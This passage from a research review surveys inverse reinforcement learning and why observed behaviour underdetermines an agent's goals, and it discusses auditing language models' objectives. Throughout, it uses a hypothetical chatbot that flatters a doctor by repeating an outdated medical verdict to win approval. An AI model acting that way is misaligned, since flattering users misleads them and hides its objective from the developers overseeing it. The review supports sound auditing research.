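| 3 | 0.690 | 0.696 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.562 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.004 |

With four equally likely candidates, an observer who learns nothing scores ln 4, or about 1.386, so the observer learned almost nothing at horizon 7. At that horizon, the driver merged between the two cars in much the same way whatever weight it gave to speed. At horizons 3 and 5, a driver who cared enough about speed went off the road to overtake the car in front, while one who cared less merged. The driver with the longer horizon cared just as much about speed, but because it planned better, its behaviour didn't show this.

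The scores also fit simple splits of the four candidates. If behaviour divides them into two pairs, the expected log loss is ln 2, or 0.693, close to the result at horizon 3. If it separates one candidate from the other three, the expected loss is ¾ × ln 3, or 0.824, which matches the result at horizon 5. The observer could use the bad driving to identify roughly which group the driver belonged to, but not the exact weight.

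A chatbot that optimizes for approval could show the same effect. Suppose a doctor rates every reply and will discover any outdated verdict within a month. If the chatbot plans only for the next rating, it repeats the doctor's 2011 view, and that error reveals its objective. If it plans for the whole month's ratings, it gives the 2019 conclusion, as a chatbot that aims for truth would, so its answer doesn't reveal which objective it has.

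Uncertainty can also make a skilled agent's goals easier to infer. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* proves that, for yes-or-no decisions, a person's trade-off between two kinds of mistake is easier to identify when the decisions are more uncertain. In some cases, the trade-off can be identified even if the person decides imperfectly.

Chan and colleagues also prove two propositions about how much more irrational behaviour can reveal than rational behaviour. In the first, one action always gives a positive reward and the others give none, but the observer does not know the size of the reward. A rational agent always takes the rewarded action, so its behaviour carries no information about the size. An agent that followed a different fixed policy for each possible size would reveal it completely, though such an agent is contrived because its behaviour is in effect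 a code for the size.

The second proposition uses ordinary Boltzmann noise. One action gives a reward of θ, a positive whole number, and the other gives 0. A rational agent always takes the first. A Boltzmann agent takes it with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−βθ)). When β is 1, that is 73% for θ = 1, 88% for θ = 2 and 95% for θ = 3. An observer who knew β and the exact probability could work out θ, though in practice estimating the probability would take many repetitions. The observer needs β because the probability depends only on β times θ, so a careful agent with a small reward can behave exactly like a careless one with a larger reward.

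### When the mistake model is wrong

All these gains require the right model of the agent's mistakes. When Chan and colleagues assumed that every agent was a Boltzmann agent with a β of 10, inference became so much worse that the differences between biases hardly mattered, and the results could be worse than making no inference at all.

They illustrate this with a small grid that has a nearby prize and a distant one. A short-sighted agent sees only the nearby prize and walks to it. An observer who assumes a Boltzmann agent would expect this only if the nearby prize were not much smaller than the distant one, and so infers that the two are similar in size.

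Inferring goals with the wrong model of mistakes can be worse than ignoring the behaviour. In an example with invented numbers, an observer starts with even odds between the hypothesis that the distant prize is much larger, which is true, and the hypothesis that the prizes are about equal. Under the Boltzmann model, a walk to the nearby prize has a probability of 5% on the first hypothesis and 50% on the second. Each such walk multiplies the odds in favour of the false hypothesis by 10, so watching more of them makes the observer more confident in the wrong answer. After three walks, the odds are 1,000 to 1 and the log loss is about 6.9, compared with 0.69 for an observer who ignored the walks.

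A rough model of the bias is often enough. Observers who knew the type of bias but had its strength wrong often did much better than those who assumed Boltzmann noise. So did observers who knew that an agent was short-sighted but modelled the wrong kind of short-sightedness, such as steep discounting instead of a short planning horizon.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how accurate the model must be. They prove that a tiny error in the model can cause a very large error in the inferred reward. Their proof relies on a bias that distorts the agent's behaviour at exactly the actions the observer sees, which they consider unlikely in practice. They also prove that, under certain conditions, the expected squared error in the reward is at most a constant times the error in the model, so improving the model lowers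 this limit. One condition is roughly that if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further does not make the action more attractive again. They give a simple navigation example that violates this condition.

Their experiments were encouraging. In one, ten people played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player sets down a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate them and used it as the true model of human behaviour. As the observer's model of the player moved from near-perfect play towards this program, the error in the inferred landing position fell, and small errors in the model never led to disastrous inferences.

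Skalse and Abate's results are less reassuring. Their 2022 paper identifies exactly which mistakes an observer who assumes Boltzmann noise can tolerate. If the agent takes every action sometimes and the best action most often, the inferred reward will have the same best policies as the true one, even if the observer has the wrong β. But if the agent's most frequent action isn't its best one, as with the smoker, the guarantee fails. An observer who needs the reward to rank every policy correctly, not just identify the best, can tolerate no error except a wrong β.

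*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that even an arbitrarily small error in the assumed discount rate can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. Suppose an agent discounts at 0.89. A reward of 890 for entering a room and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later cancel out, so an agent with both behaves just like one with neither. An observer who assumes a rate of 0.9 must therefore infer the same reward function for both agents. But at 0.9, the reward and penalty add up to a loss of 10, which could outweigh all the agent's other rewards, so the observer must be badly wrong about at least one of the agents.

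Such theorems rule out a guarantee that covers every possible reward, but they don't show that inference usually fails. Skalse and Abate note that a shorter list of candidate rewards might avoid the problem. The observer in Chan and colleagues' random environments had only 64 candidates, which may be one reason rough models worked there. Someone comparing only approval, truth and outcome targets has a similar advantage if the system's real objective is one of the three.

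### Learning the biases from data

An observer who doesn't know which bias an agent has could try to learn it from the agent's behaviour. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this idea in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. The student probably underestimated the work. An observer who assumed hyperbolic discounting instead might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night. An AI assistant that believed this might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy rewriting it.

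Shah and colleagues represented the agent's planner, the function that turns a reward into behaviour, with a neural network trained on examples. Armstrong and Mindermann had already proved that if the planner can be any function at all, no amount of behaviour reveals the reward. Shah and colleagues therefore assumed that an agent plans in the same way in similar environments, and made one of two further assumptions. In one version, the observer knew the agent's reward on some tasks and learned the planner from those. In the other, the observer assumed that the agent was close to rational, trained the network to imitate a rational planner, and then adjusted the planner and the rewards together.

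The experiments covered 12 simulated agents, including rational, short-sighted, overconfident and noisy ones, in 14-by-14 grids. The score was the true reward that a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Network trained on a perfectly rational agent | 67.0% |
| Network trained on a Boltzmann agent | 79.7% |
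| Network learns the planner, with some rewards known | 89.5% |
| Network learns the planner, starting from a rational one | 86.4% |
| Network learns the planner, with no starting assumption | 2.6% |
| Exact calculation that assumes a rational agent | 71.9% |

Learning the bias was better on average than assuming the wrong one, but Shah and colleagues concluded that the network's inaccuracy outweighed that benefit. On a perfectly rational agent, the exact calculation scored 98.1% and the networks that learned the planner scored about 87%. But the exact calculation scored only 8.7% on a Boltzmann agent, so its advantage depends on having roughly the right model of the agent.

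The network with no starting assumption shows that accurate predictions are not enough to infer goals. When the researchers moved the walls and asked each method to predict a rational agent's next moves, this network was right 72% of the time, against 64% for the one that started from a rational planner. Yet its inferred rewards were almost useless, because nothing in its training distinguished an agent that pursues a reward from one that avoids the opposite reward.

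### When the observed agent is an AI system

An AI system is easy to question repeatedly, and its internal state may provide evidence about its beliefs. Evans and colleagues had to infer their agents' beliefs from where the agents walked.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, move through grids with walls to reach a goal. They then trained a separate network to reconstruct the model's picture of the grid from its internal activity. On average, 57.9% of the model's wrong moves would have been right on the reconstructed map. This suggests that many of the errors came from a false picture of the grid rather than from failing to pursue the goal.

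The evidence is suggestive at best. There are only four possible moves, so some of the matches would occur by chance. The reconstruction got only about 70% of the squares right, and the model's moves overall fitted the true grid slightly better than the reconstructed one. Altering the internal activity at a single layer didn't change the model's behaviour, so the researchers could not confirm that the model was using the grid they had decoded.

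Their experiment also shows how an AI system's mistakes can suggest a goal it may not have. In some grids the researchers placed a key that opened nothing. The model picked it up in 17% of its attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. An observer who assumed Boltzmann noise might conclude that the model valued keys. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned from its training text that keys usually bring progress in games. This bias is not on the lists that psychologists and economists have compiled.

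An observer can also borrow a model of human choice. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses one that psychologists developed to explain polite speech. In the paper's scenarios, someone has baked a cake and asks what a speaker thought of it. The prompt gives the speaker's real opinion, from one to five stars, and the language model chooses one of eight descriptions. Because the opinion is in the prompt, a false belief about the cake can't explain a flattering answer.

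The speaker in this model makes Boltzmann choices based on a weighted sum of three things: how accurately the listener will learn the real opinion, how pleased the listener will be, and how honest or kind the speaker will seem. The first two resemble a truth target and an approval target. The researchers estimated the weights from each language model's answers, and tested the method by telling the models to be informative or to make the listener feel good. The estimates moved in the expected directions. For example, telling the models to make the listener feel good lowered the estimated weight on accuracy.

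This shows that the method can detect a goal set in the prompt, but it doesn't show that the weights describe a model's own objective when the prompt sets no goal. Some of the scenarios asked what a person would say, so a language model could have been predicting human manners instead of expressing its own preferences. Murthy and colleagues also warn that the goals in their model come from studies of people and may not be the best ones for describing language models.

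Two further assumptions are risky for AI systems. The first is that the policy doesn't change over time, which *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out is assumed by earlier methods for modelling human error. Developers keep training their systems, so errors collected from one version may not describe the next. The second is that the observer knows the system's beliefs about the world. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines what an observer can predict without that knowledge. Several sets of beliefs may fit everything the system has done but lead to different actions in a new environment.

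## Why behaviour alone cannot separate goals from mistakes

Shah and colleagues' network could not recover an agent's goal when it had to learn the agent's mistakes from behaviour with no starting assumption. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) shows that the difficulty is general. Even someone who knows what an agent would do in every possible situation can't separate its goal from its mistakes without further assumptions.

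### A policy as the output of a planner

The proof divides an agent into two parts. The reward function R gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1, and the planner p turns it into a policy π. All the agent's skill, biases and false beliefs belong to the planner. The agent's behaviour is then

p(R) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the agent's whole policy π and how the environment works. The observer then looks for a planner p and a reward function R that together produce π. A shortage of data therefore can't explain the failure to separate goals from mistakes.

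Suppose a chatbot always agrees with its user. It gives the 2011 verdict on antibiotics to a doctor who believes that verdict, and the 2019 conclusion to a doctor who believes that one. By the first theorem, for any policy π and any reward, some planner turns that reward into π. The proof uses a planner that ignores its reward and always returns π. With this planner, the chatbot would agree with everyone whether its reward was for approval, for truth or for using the letter e.

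Three pairs of planner and reward fit any policy. Armstrong and Mindermann call these pairs degenerate because each is just the policy in another form.

| Planner | Reward | What the pair implies about the agreeable chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and always returns π | 0 for everything | It has no objective and agrees out of habit |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | Its only objective is to agree, and it never makes a mistake |
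| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | Its objective is to avoid agreeing, and it fails every time |

Few people would believe the third explanation, but it fits the chatbot's behaviour as well as the other two.

### The same behaviour with the opposite goal

A more troubling result starts from a sensible explanation. For any planner p, define a reversed planner −p, which does with each reward what p would do with the opposite reward. If the reward is reversed as well, the two reversals cancel:

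−p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π.

Every explanation therefore has a twin with the opposite goal. If a skilled planner and a reward for approval explain the chatbot's behaviour, so do a reward for disapproval and a planner that always picks the worst action for its goal. False beliefs supply a further explanation:

| Objective | Planner | Reply to a doctor who believes the 2011 verdict |
|---|---|---|
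| Approval | Works out what the doctor wants to hear and says it | Agrees |
| Truth | Tries to give the correct answer, but assumes that users are always right | Agrees |
| Disapproval | Tries to annoy the doctor, but always picks the reply that pleases most | Agrees |

These explanations call for different remedies. In the first case, a developer might change what training rewards. In the second, they might correct the false belief. In the third, making the chatbot a better planner would make it hostile.

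The result can also be put in terms of Bayes factors. To calculate how probable a policy is given a reward, the observer must average over planners:

P(π | R) = Σₚ P(π | R, p) × P(p).

Behaviour can't determine P(p), the probability of each planner before any observation. If the observer considers every planner as likely as its reverse, the probability of the observed behaviour, summed over planners, is the same for the goal R and its opposite −R. The Bayes factor between them is then 1, however long the observer watches.

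### What the ambiguity can cost

Armstrong and Mindermann were mainly concerned with machines that infer what people want and then act on it. They use a bound on regret, the gap between what a policy earns under some reward and the most that any policy could earn:

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R).

Whatever policy the machine follows, there is some reward for which its regret is at least half of the worst regret possible. For example, suppose a machine picks one of two replies for someone, each worth between −1 and 1 to that person, and doesn't know which they prefer. If it always picks the first, it could lose 2 points, the worst regret possible, because the first might be worth −1 and the second 1. If it tosses a coin, its expected loss is at most 1 point, and no other policy has a better worst case.

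Everitt and colleagues had proved the bound in 2017 for machines that receive a corrupted reward signal. One reviewer thought this part of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper added little and advised them to emphasise their results on simplicity (NeurIPS, 2018). The bound also matters less for diagnosing a chatbot, because developers who want to know a chatbot's objective usually don't intend to pursue that objective themselves.

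### Why a preference for simplicity does not settle it

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about the theorem, describes a theory in which tiny invisible angels push particles around exactly as Einstein's equations predict. No experiment could favour Einstein over the angels, but a physicist would make the same predictions with either theory. Choosing between theories of a person's preferences matters more, because the choice can change how a machine treats that person. A comment on the post gives the example of a machine that watches someone drink coffee every day and never take heroin. The machine might conclude that coffee is a bad habit the person would like to drop, or that avoiding heroin is a mistake, since the person would want more after trying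 it. Both conclusions can fit everything the person does, but a machine that acted on the second would be dangerous.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. A program for any pair (p, R) that fits the behaviour becomes a program for π if we add the short instruction "apply p to R", so no such pair can be much simpler than π. A program for π becomes a program for any of the three degenerate pairs if we add a few short instructions, so those pairs are about as simple as an explanation can be.

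In an invented example, the shortest program for π is 10,000 bits long, the degenerate pairs take 10,100 bits, and a realistic account of the agent's goals and biases takes 10,500. The usual simplicity prior halves a pair's probability for each extra bit, so the observer would consider a degenerate pair 2⁴⁰⁰ times as likely as the realistic one. The reversed twin of the realistic pair is longer than the original by only the few bits needed for two minus signs.

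Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the problem. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but Armstrong and Mindermann expect it would allow others that divide the complexity differently.

### How far the result reaches

The theorem that any reward fits any policy is solid, but the simplicity results are less so, and Armstrong and Mindermann call some of them semi-formal. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the realistic pair is the single character 0. The results hold for languages that Armstrong and Mindermann call reasonable, meaning those that can express operations such as "apply p to R" briefly. One NeurIPS reviewer objected that the submitted version relied on a constant that might be very large, but found the reply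 to a related objection convincing and raised the paper's score.

The claim that a realistic pair is more complex than a degenerate one is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with facts about people. Seeing an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of their social security number, changes what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would have to include many details like these. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, so any division into goals and biases contains information about whoever made it as well as about the agent.

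One objection to this argument is that the shortest program for π might store the agent's real planner and reward and apply the planner to the reward. The real pair would then be as simple as the policy, and the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer because they would have to include the policy's program. A difference of only ten bits would make the real pair about 1,000 times as likely as a degenerate one. The proof treats such small differences as ties, so it can't show which pair is more likely.

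The facts about people also carry over poorly to chatbots. The three goals an observer would compare (approval, truth and outcomes) are easy to describe, and a chatbot's biases may be fewer or stranger than a person's. But the reversed twins remain, because reversing a planner takes the same two minus signs for a chatbot as for a person.

The theorem's most important limit is that it assumes the observer sees only behaviour. *Learning human preferences*, a later forum post, calls a complete map from an agent's inputs to its outputs "black-box knowledge". The theorem doesn't apply to someone who can also examine the agent's internals, or who already has good reason to think some planners are more likely than others.

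### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "normative assumptions" for beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as approximately rational behaviour. Observation alone cannot supply these assumptions. They compare this to David Hume's point that no set of facts about how things are can establish how they ought to be. People often agree when they judge one another's goals and mistakes, so they must share some of these assumptions.

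Some of the assumptions are so ordinary that they are easy to miss. For example, the noisy-rational model assumes that an agent picks better actions more often than worse ones. This rules out the chatbot that tries to annoy people but always pleases them. The observer needs a further assumption about the chatbot's beliefs to rule out the one that aims at truth and believes that users are always right.

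The essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015) reached a similar view without a theorem. Christiano imagines a researcher who has unlimited computing power and a table of everything a person would do after any sequence of observations, and who must find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano considers even this version wide open. Models are usually judged by predictive accuracy, but a perfectly accurate model of a person only lets a machine imitate them, mistakes included. To do better, the machine needs a model of which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. Christiano calls this error model "the main affair" and doubts that writing one would be any easier than writing a complete model of human behaviour.

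A principled answer to what the brain optimizes might be reproductive success, but that isn't what we want to know. A similar answer for a chatbot would be its training score, which may differ from its objective. Christiano is more hopeful about narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, where people behave almost rationally and a simple error model is roughly right. Medical questions with an answer key may be narrow enough for such a model, but advice on running a hospital probably isn't.

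Assumptions about goals are harder to justify for AI systems than for animals. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are reasonable guesses about what drives an animal in most situations. Researchers have no such list for language models and disagree about whether the models have drives.

### Milder ambiguity, and small errors that matter

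Armstrong and Mindermann separate their problem from two milder kinds of ambiguity that Amin and Singh described in 2016. The first is harmless, because doubling every reward or adding the same constant to all of them does not change which actions are best. The second arises when an agent has been in too few environments to show what it pursues, like the one trained only in mazes with red doors. Watching it in more mazes can resolve this. An unknown planner is a worse problem because reversing both the planner and the reward gives the same behaviour in every maze.

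Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the ambiguity that remains when the observer's model of mistakes is right from the errors that arise when it is wrong. The ambiguity can be harmless. If the observer correctly assumes that an agent makes noisy-rational choices, every reward that fits the agent's complete policy ranks all possible policies in the same order. If the observer instead assumes a perfect agent, the rewards that fit may agree on the best policy but disagree about the rest, because a perfect agent never shows which of two bad options it considers worse.

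Skalse and Abate also prove that a small error in the observed behaviour can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. This holds for any model in which a slight change in the reward never causes a sudden jump in behaviour, including the noisy-rational one. Suppose β is 1 and a chatbot values agreeing with users 0.02 points more than correcting them. It agrees 50.5% of the time. If it instead valued correcting them 0.02 points more, it would agree 49.5% of the time. An observer whose estimate of the agreement rate is off by one percentage point could therefore infer the opposite goal.

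An observer's error about how the world works can have the same effect. Suppose a certain reply pleases half of all doctors and annoys the other half. If a chatbot has a reward of 100 for pleasing a doctor and a penalty of 100 for annoying one, the two cancel out on average, and it treats the reply exactly as a chatbot with neither would. An observer who thinks the reply pleases 51% of doctors calculates that it is worth 2 points on average to the first chatbot. When that chatbot shows no preference for the reply, the observer wrongly rules out its real reward.

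Skalse and Abate conclude that observers should use inverse reinforcement learning cautiously and check the rewards it produces. But their theorems describe worst cases. If a chatbot repeats doctors' mistakes 95% of the time, a one-point error in that figure would not reverse its apparent goal, because 95% is far from the 50% line.

### Judges who make mistakes by almost any standard

Economists face the same problem when they ask whether experts decide badly or value different things. Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, studied New York City judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial. They are supposed to consider only the risk that a defendant will fail to appear in court. A judge who seems to release the wrong people may misjudge that risk, may care about something else, or may have noticed something in the courtroom that the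 records omit. Researchers also can't observe whether a detained defendant would have appeared if released.

Rambachan proves that without further assumptions no pattern of decisions could show a mistake. If a judge's preferences may depend on every recorded fact about a defendant, or if the detained defendants might have done anything, some combination of preferences and private information can explain all the decisions. Three assumptions make a test possible:

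- The judge dislikes both detaining someone who would have appeared and releasing someone who fails to, and chooses whichever option has the lower expected cost.
- Only some characteristics, such as race and age, can affect how much the judge dislikes each error. Others, such as a record of missed court dates, affect only the judge's estimate of risk. Economists call this an exclusion restriction.
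- Within a given courtroom and shift, chance largely determines which judge hears which case.

Under the first two assumptions, the judge has a cutoff t for defendants of the same race and age, and releases those whose risk appears to be below it. If the judge's beliefs are accurate, then in every such group

failure rate among the released ≤ t ≤ failure rate among the detained.

The third assumption limits how many of the detained defendants could have failed to appear if released. In an invented example, a strict judge releases 60 of 100 defendants in one group, and 6 of them fail to appear. Lenient judges release 90 of every 100 similar defendants, and 9 fail to appear. Even if the other 10 would all have failed to appear, the total would be at most 19 in 100. Subtracting the strict judge's 6 leaves at most 13 of the 40 defendants that judge detained, or 32.5%. If the same judge releases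 people from another group, of the same race and age, and 40% of them fail to appear, no single cutoff can explain both decisions. Private information can't explain them either, because the rule holds whatever the judge noticed in court.

Rambachan applied the test to the 25 judges who heard the most cases between November 2008 and November 2013, 243,118 cases in total. A model trained on other judges' releases grouped defendants into ten levels of predicted risk. The table shows the share of the 25 judges who failed, after a correction that keeps the chance of wrongly flagging even one judge to about 5%.

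| Characteristics that may affect a judge's preferences | Judges who failed the test |
|---|---|
| None | 24% |
| Race | 24% |
| Race and age | 20% |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 32% |

If the assumptions hold, at least five of the 25 judges therefore made systematic mistakes. Their decisions implied that they underestimated the difference between the safest and the riskiest defendants. A judge who passes the test may still make mistakes that it can't detect. The version Rambachan published in 2024 also gives a figure of at least 20%.

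A failed test could also mean that an assumption is wrong. A judge who wants to punish people for missing court in the past, whatever their present risk, would violate the exclusion restriction without misjudging anyone's risk. Rambachan notes that a researcher may base the restriction on legal or social views about what ought to affect a judge's preferences. That makes it a normative assumption in almost the same sense as Armstrong and Mindermann's. It is also a modest one, since it lets a judge weigh the two errors in any proportion and have any private information.

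A developer could test a chatbot in a similar way. If the chatbot aims at truth, a user's claimed seniority should affect its answers only by changing how likely it thinks the user is to be right. Suppose that on comparable questions it accepts claims from self-described experts that are right 30% of the time, and rejects claims from students that are right 50% of the time. A system that aimed at truth and had accurate beliefs would not do both. The developer would have the correct answer to every question, whereas outcomes are missing for detained defendants. But the result would still not show whether the chatbot sought the experts' approval or overestimated their knowledge.

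### What a developer can add

Unlike an observer of human judges, a developer can examine how a system changed during training. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) includes a method in which one language model reads another's answers from successive stages of training. The first model is instructed to identify distinct objectives that the answers appear to follow, each with a clear trend and specific enough for a typical person to understand. The trends show what changed during training, but many objectives could produce the same trend.

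Even so, a training record can make strange planners less plausible. Suppose a chatbot became more agreeable as training made it better at mathematics, programming and medicine. If its goal were to earn disapproval, it would have become steadily worse at pursuing that goal while improving in those subjects. The record doesn't rule this out, but an observer who assumes that planning skill is fairly general has good reason to reject it.

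Developers can also change what a model believes and see whether its answers change. If the agreeable chatbot learned that users are often wrong and then began to correct them, it would become more likely that the chatbot aims for true answers. This inference assumes that the training changed the belief but not the objective.

Looking inside a system provides evidence about its goals that its behaviour can't. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player called Alice, who has a very strong hand and must call or fold against Bob. Only one unlikely hand would beat hers, but Bob is playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win the money, or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win a large pot. If she wants the money, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. If she wants to seduce Bob, she estimates it from his confident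 manner and calls if it is below 50%. She calls in both cases, but anyone who could see how she decided would know which goal she had.

Reading the procedure helps only if its parts mean what they appear to mean. A quantity labelled "chance of winning" in a diagram of Alice's mind might represent something else. Language models don't come with labels, so researchers have to work out what their internal activity represents, as Arghal and colleagues tried to do with the maps of grids. Asking the model is not reliable. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* notes that language models often contradict themselves, and that when a model only produces text, it is unclear which of the statements reflects its belief. If the antibiotic chatbot cites the 2019 review in one conversation and denies it in another, a developer needs evidence from inside the model, or from actions that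 depend on the answer, to decide whether it knew the review's conclusion when it agreed with the doctor.

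## Reconstructing a language model's reward from its outputs

A developer who keeps a copy of a chatbot from before RLHF can compare its answers with those of the trained version. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) used such comparisons to infer what the training had rewarded. Most research that applies inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to language models has a different purpose. For example, Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, review IRL as a way to build reward models from human data for training.

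The researchers give the same prompt to a model from before and after RLHF and pair the two outputs. They fit a reward function that scores the RLHF model's output above the original model's in as many pairs as possible. Because they carried out the RLHF themselves, they know the true reward and can check the fitted one against it. They also retrain the original model with the fitted reward to see whether it behaves like the RLHF version.

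Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, state the assumption that turns a change in behaviour into a reward:

P_after(answer | prompt) = P_before(answer | prompt) × exp(R(prompt, answer) / c) / Z.

Z rescales the probabilities for each prompt so that they add up to 1, and c sets how strongly training holds the model to its old behaviour. Suppose the antibiotic chatbot agreed with mistaken doctors 20% of the time before RLHF and 80% afterwards. Agreeing became four times as likely and correcting the doctor a quarter as likely. If c is 1, the reward for agreeing exceeds the reward for correcting the doctor by ln 4 − ln ¼ = ln 16, or about 2.77.

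This is noisy-rational choice with the pre-RLHF model as the starting point, so the recovered reward leaves out any habit that RLHF did not change. If the chatbot had learned from its pretraining text to agree with people, and RLHF had no effect on this habit, the recovered reward for agreeing would be zero.

### Recovering a toxicity reward

Joselowitz and colleagues trained two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text. The reward they fitted was a weighted sum of the model's internal features. They used it to sort 500 comments into toxic and harmless, and reported 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger.

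In a closer analysis of the larger model, the recovered reward and the true one classified 72% of the test comments the same way. Only the recovered reward matched the human label on 14.6% of the comments, and only the true reward did on the other 13.4%. So a recovered reward can be as accurate as the true one and still disagree with it on more than a quarter of the comments. This matters for an audit because a model may have learned from the true reward's mistakes, which a recovered reward with different mistakes will not reveal. Some of the recovered reward's accuracy may also come from the human labels, since the researchers describe fitting it on batches from 1,500 labelled comments.

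Retraining the smaller model with the recovered reward cut the measured probability of a toxic output from 12.4% to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% after the original RLHF. The larger model also ended up close to its RLHF version, but this is weak evidence because RLHF had only lowered that probability from 23.7% to 22.2%.

The method failed when RLHF had barely changed the outputs. In one such case, the reward recovered from the smaller model classified every test comment as harmless, and retraining with it raised the probability of a toxic output to 16.5%.

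Even successful runs left the usual IRL ambiguity about which reward is the right one. Joselowitz and colleagues saved 60 versions of the reward during fitting and compared eight that classified comments about equally well. Some mainly penalized toxic text, while others mainly rewarded harmless text. The researchers see this variety as a strength because developers can choose the version that suits them. It is less helpful to an auditor, who wants to know which version describes the audited model.

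### Learning from the pairs that the reward gets wrong

In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the ambiguity by concentrating on the most difficult pairs, which they call failures. These are pairs that the fitted reward puts in the wrong order or scores almost equally, not mistakes by the language model. If RLHF taught the chatbot to agree with a mistaken doctor, a fitted reward that scores the correct answer higher has failed on that pair, even though the chatbot gave the wrong medical answer.

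For each pair, the method calculates the margin

Δ = R(later output) − R(earlier output)

and flags the pair if Δ falls below a threshold. The threshold changes during fitting so that obvious errors come first and subtler ones later. A second version also uses toxicity labels, and flags any text whose score contradicts its label.

The reward is the sum of two parts, one fitted to all the pairs and one fitted only to the flagged pairs. An ordinary pair has a penalty of max(0, M − Δ), where M is the required margin, set at 0.8. Flagged pairs must reach a larger margin. For example, if that margin is 1.2, a pair with a Δ of 0.5 has a penalty of 0.7 if it is flagged and 0.3 if it is not. The penalties on flagged pairs also get extra weight, which starts at 10 and shrinks during fitting. A variant replaces the fixed margin with the noisy-rational curve.

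Patel and colleagues tested the method on models with 135 million to 410 million parameters, using 20,000 pairs for each and a toxicity classifier as the true reward. The table gives results for the largest model. F1 combines missed toxic texts and false alarms into one score. The distance measures how far the recovered scores are from the true ones after removing differences of scale.

| Method | F1 (higher is better) | Distance from true reward (lower is better) |
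|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL | 0.75–0.76 | 0.69–0.71 |
| Failure-aware, using toxicity labels | 0.75–0.76 | 0.63–0.67 |
| Failure-aware, using only the reward's own margins | 0.77–0.80 | 0.82–0.85 |

According to the paper's text, the version without labels had the smallest distance from the true reward, but in its reported numbers that version had the largest. An auditor who doesn't know the objective could use only this version, because they wouldn't know what to label. It was the best at telling toxic text from harmless text, but its scores were the least like the true reward's.

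The failure-aware method produced a more useful toxicity reward than standard IRL. It correctly classified 82.5% of 10,000 comments from another source, compared with 77.0% for standard IRL. Retraining a model with the failure-aware reward reduced its toxicity rate to about 6%, compared with 9% for the standard IRL reward and 4% for the true reward.

### Why a smaller set of rewards may not be a better one

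Patel and colleagues prove that their method narrows the set of possible rewards. Write θ for the reward's weights and d for the difference between the features of the later and earlier outputs. An ordinary pair requires

θ · d ≥ M,

and a flagged pair requires θ · d to reach a larger number. Any weights that meet the stricter requirement also meet the ordinary one, so the new set lies inside the old one.

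The proof is correct, but it would work for any extra requirement, including a false one. A smaller set is an improvement only if it still contains the true reward. If two pairs impose contradictory requirements, no weights satisfy both, so the set is as small as possible but empty.

Contradictory pairs are common because both versions of a model choose their outputs partly at random. Take 100 pairs from the chatbot that agreed with mistaken doctors 20% of the time before RLHF and 80% afterwards:

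| Earlier answer | Later answer | Expected pairs | Result for a reward that correctly scores agreeing higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the doctor | Agrees | 64 | Right order |
| Same as the later answer | Same as the earlier answer | 32 | Tie |
| Agrees | Corrects the doctor | 4 | Wrong order |

The correct reward would fail on the last 36 pairs, and none of them is evidence that training rewarded agreement. If the noisy-rational version counts every pair equally, it estimates the advantage of agreeing as ln(64/4), or about 2.77, which is correct. If it counts each of the four reversed pairs ten times, the estimate falls to ln(64/40), or about 0.47. Requiring a wide margin on the tied pairs could also make the inferred reward depend on irrelevant differences in wording.

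Patel and colleagues limit this distortion by reducing the extra weight during fitting. In the version without labels, they also cut the share of flagged pairs from 20% to zero. They acknowledge that their method may mistake an ambiguous preference for an error. In their tests, when few pairs went from toxic to harmless text, the failure-aware method did no better than standard IRL and sometimes did worse.

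### A distribution over rewards

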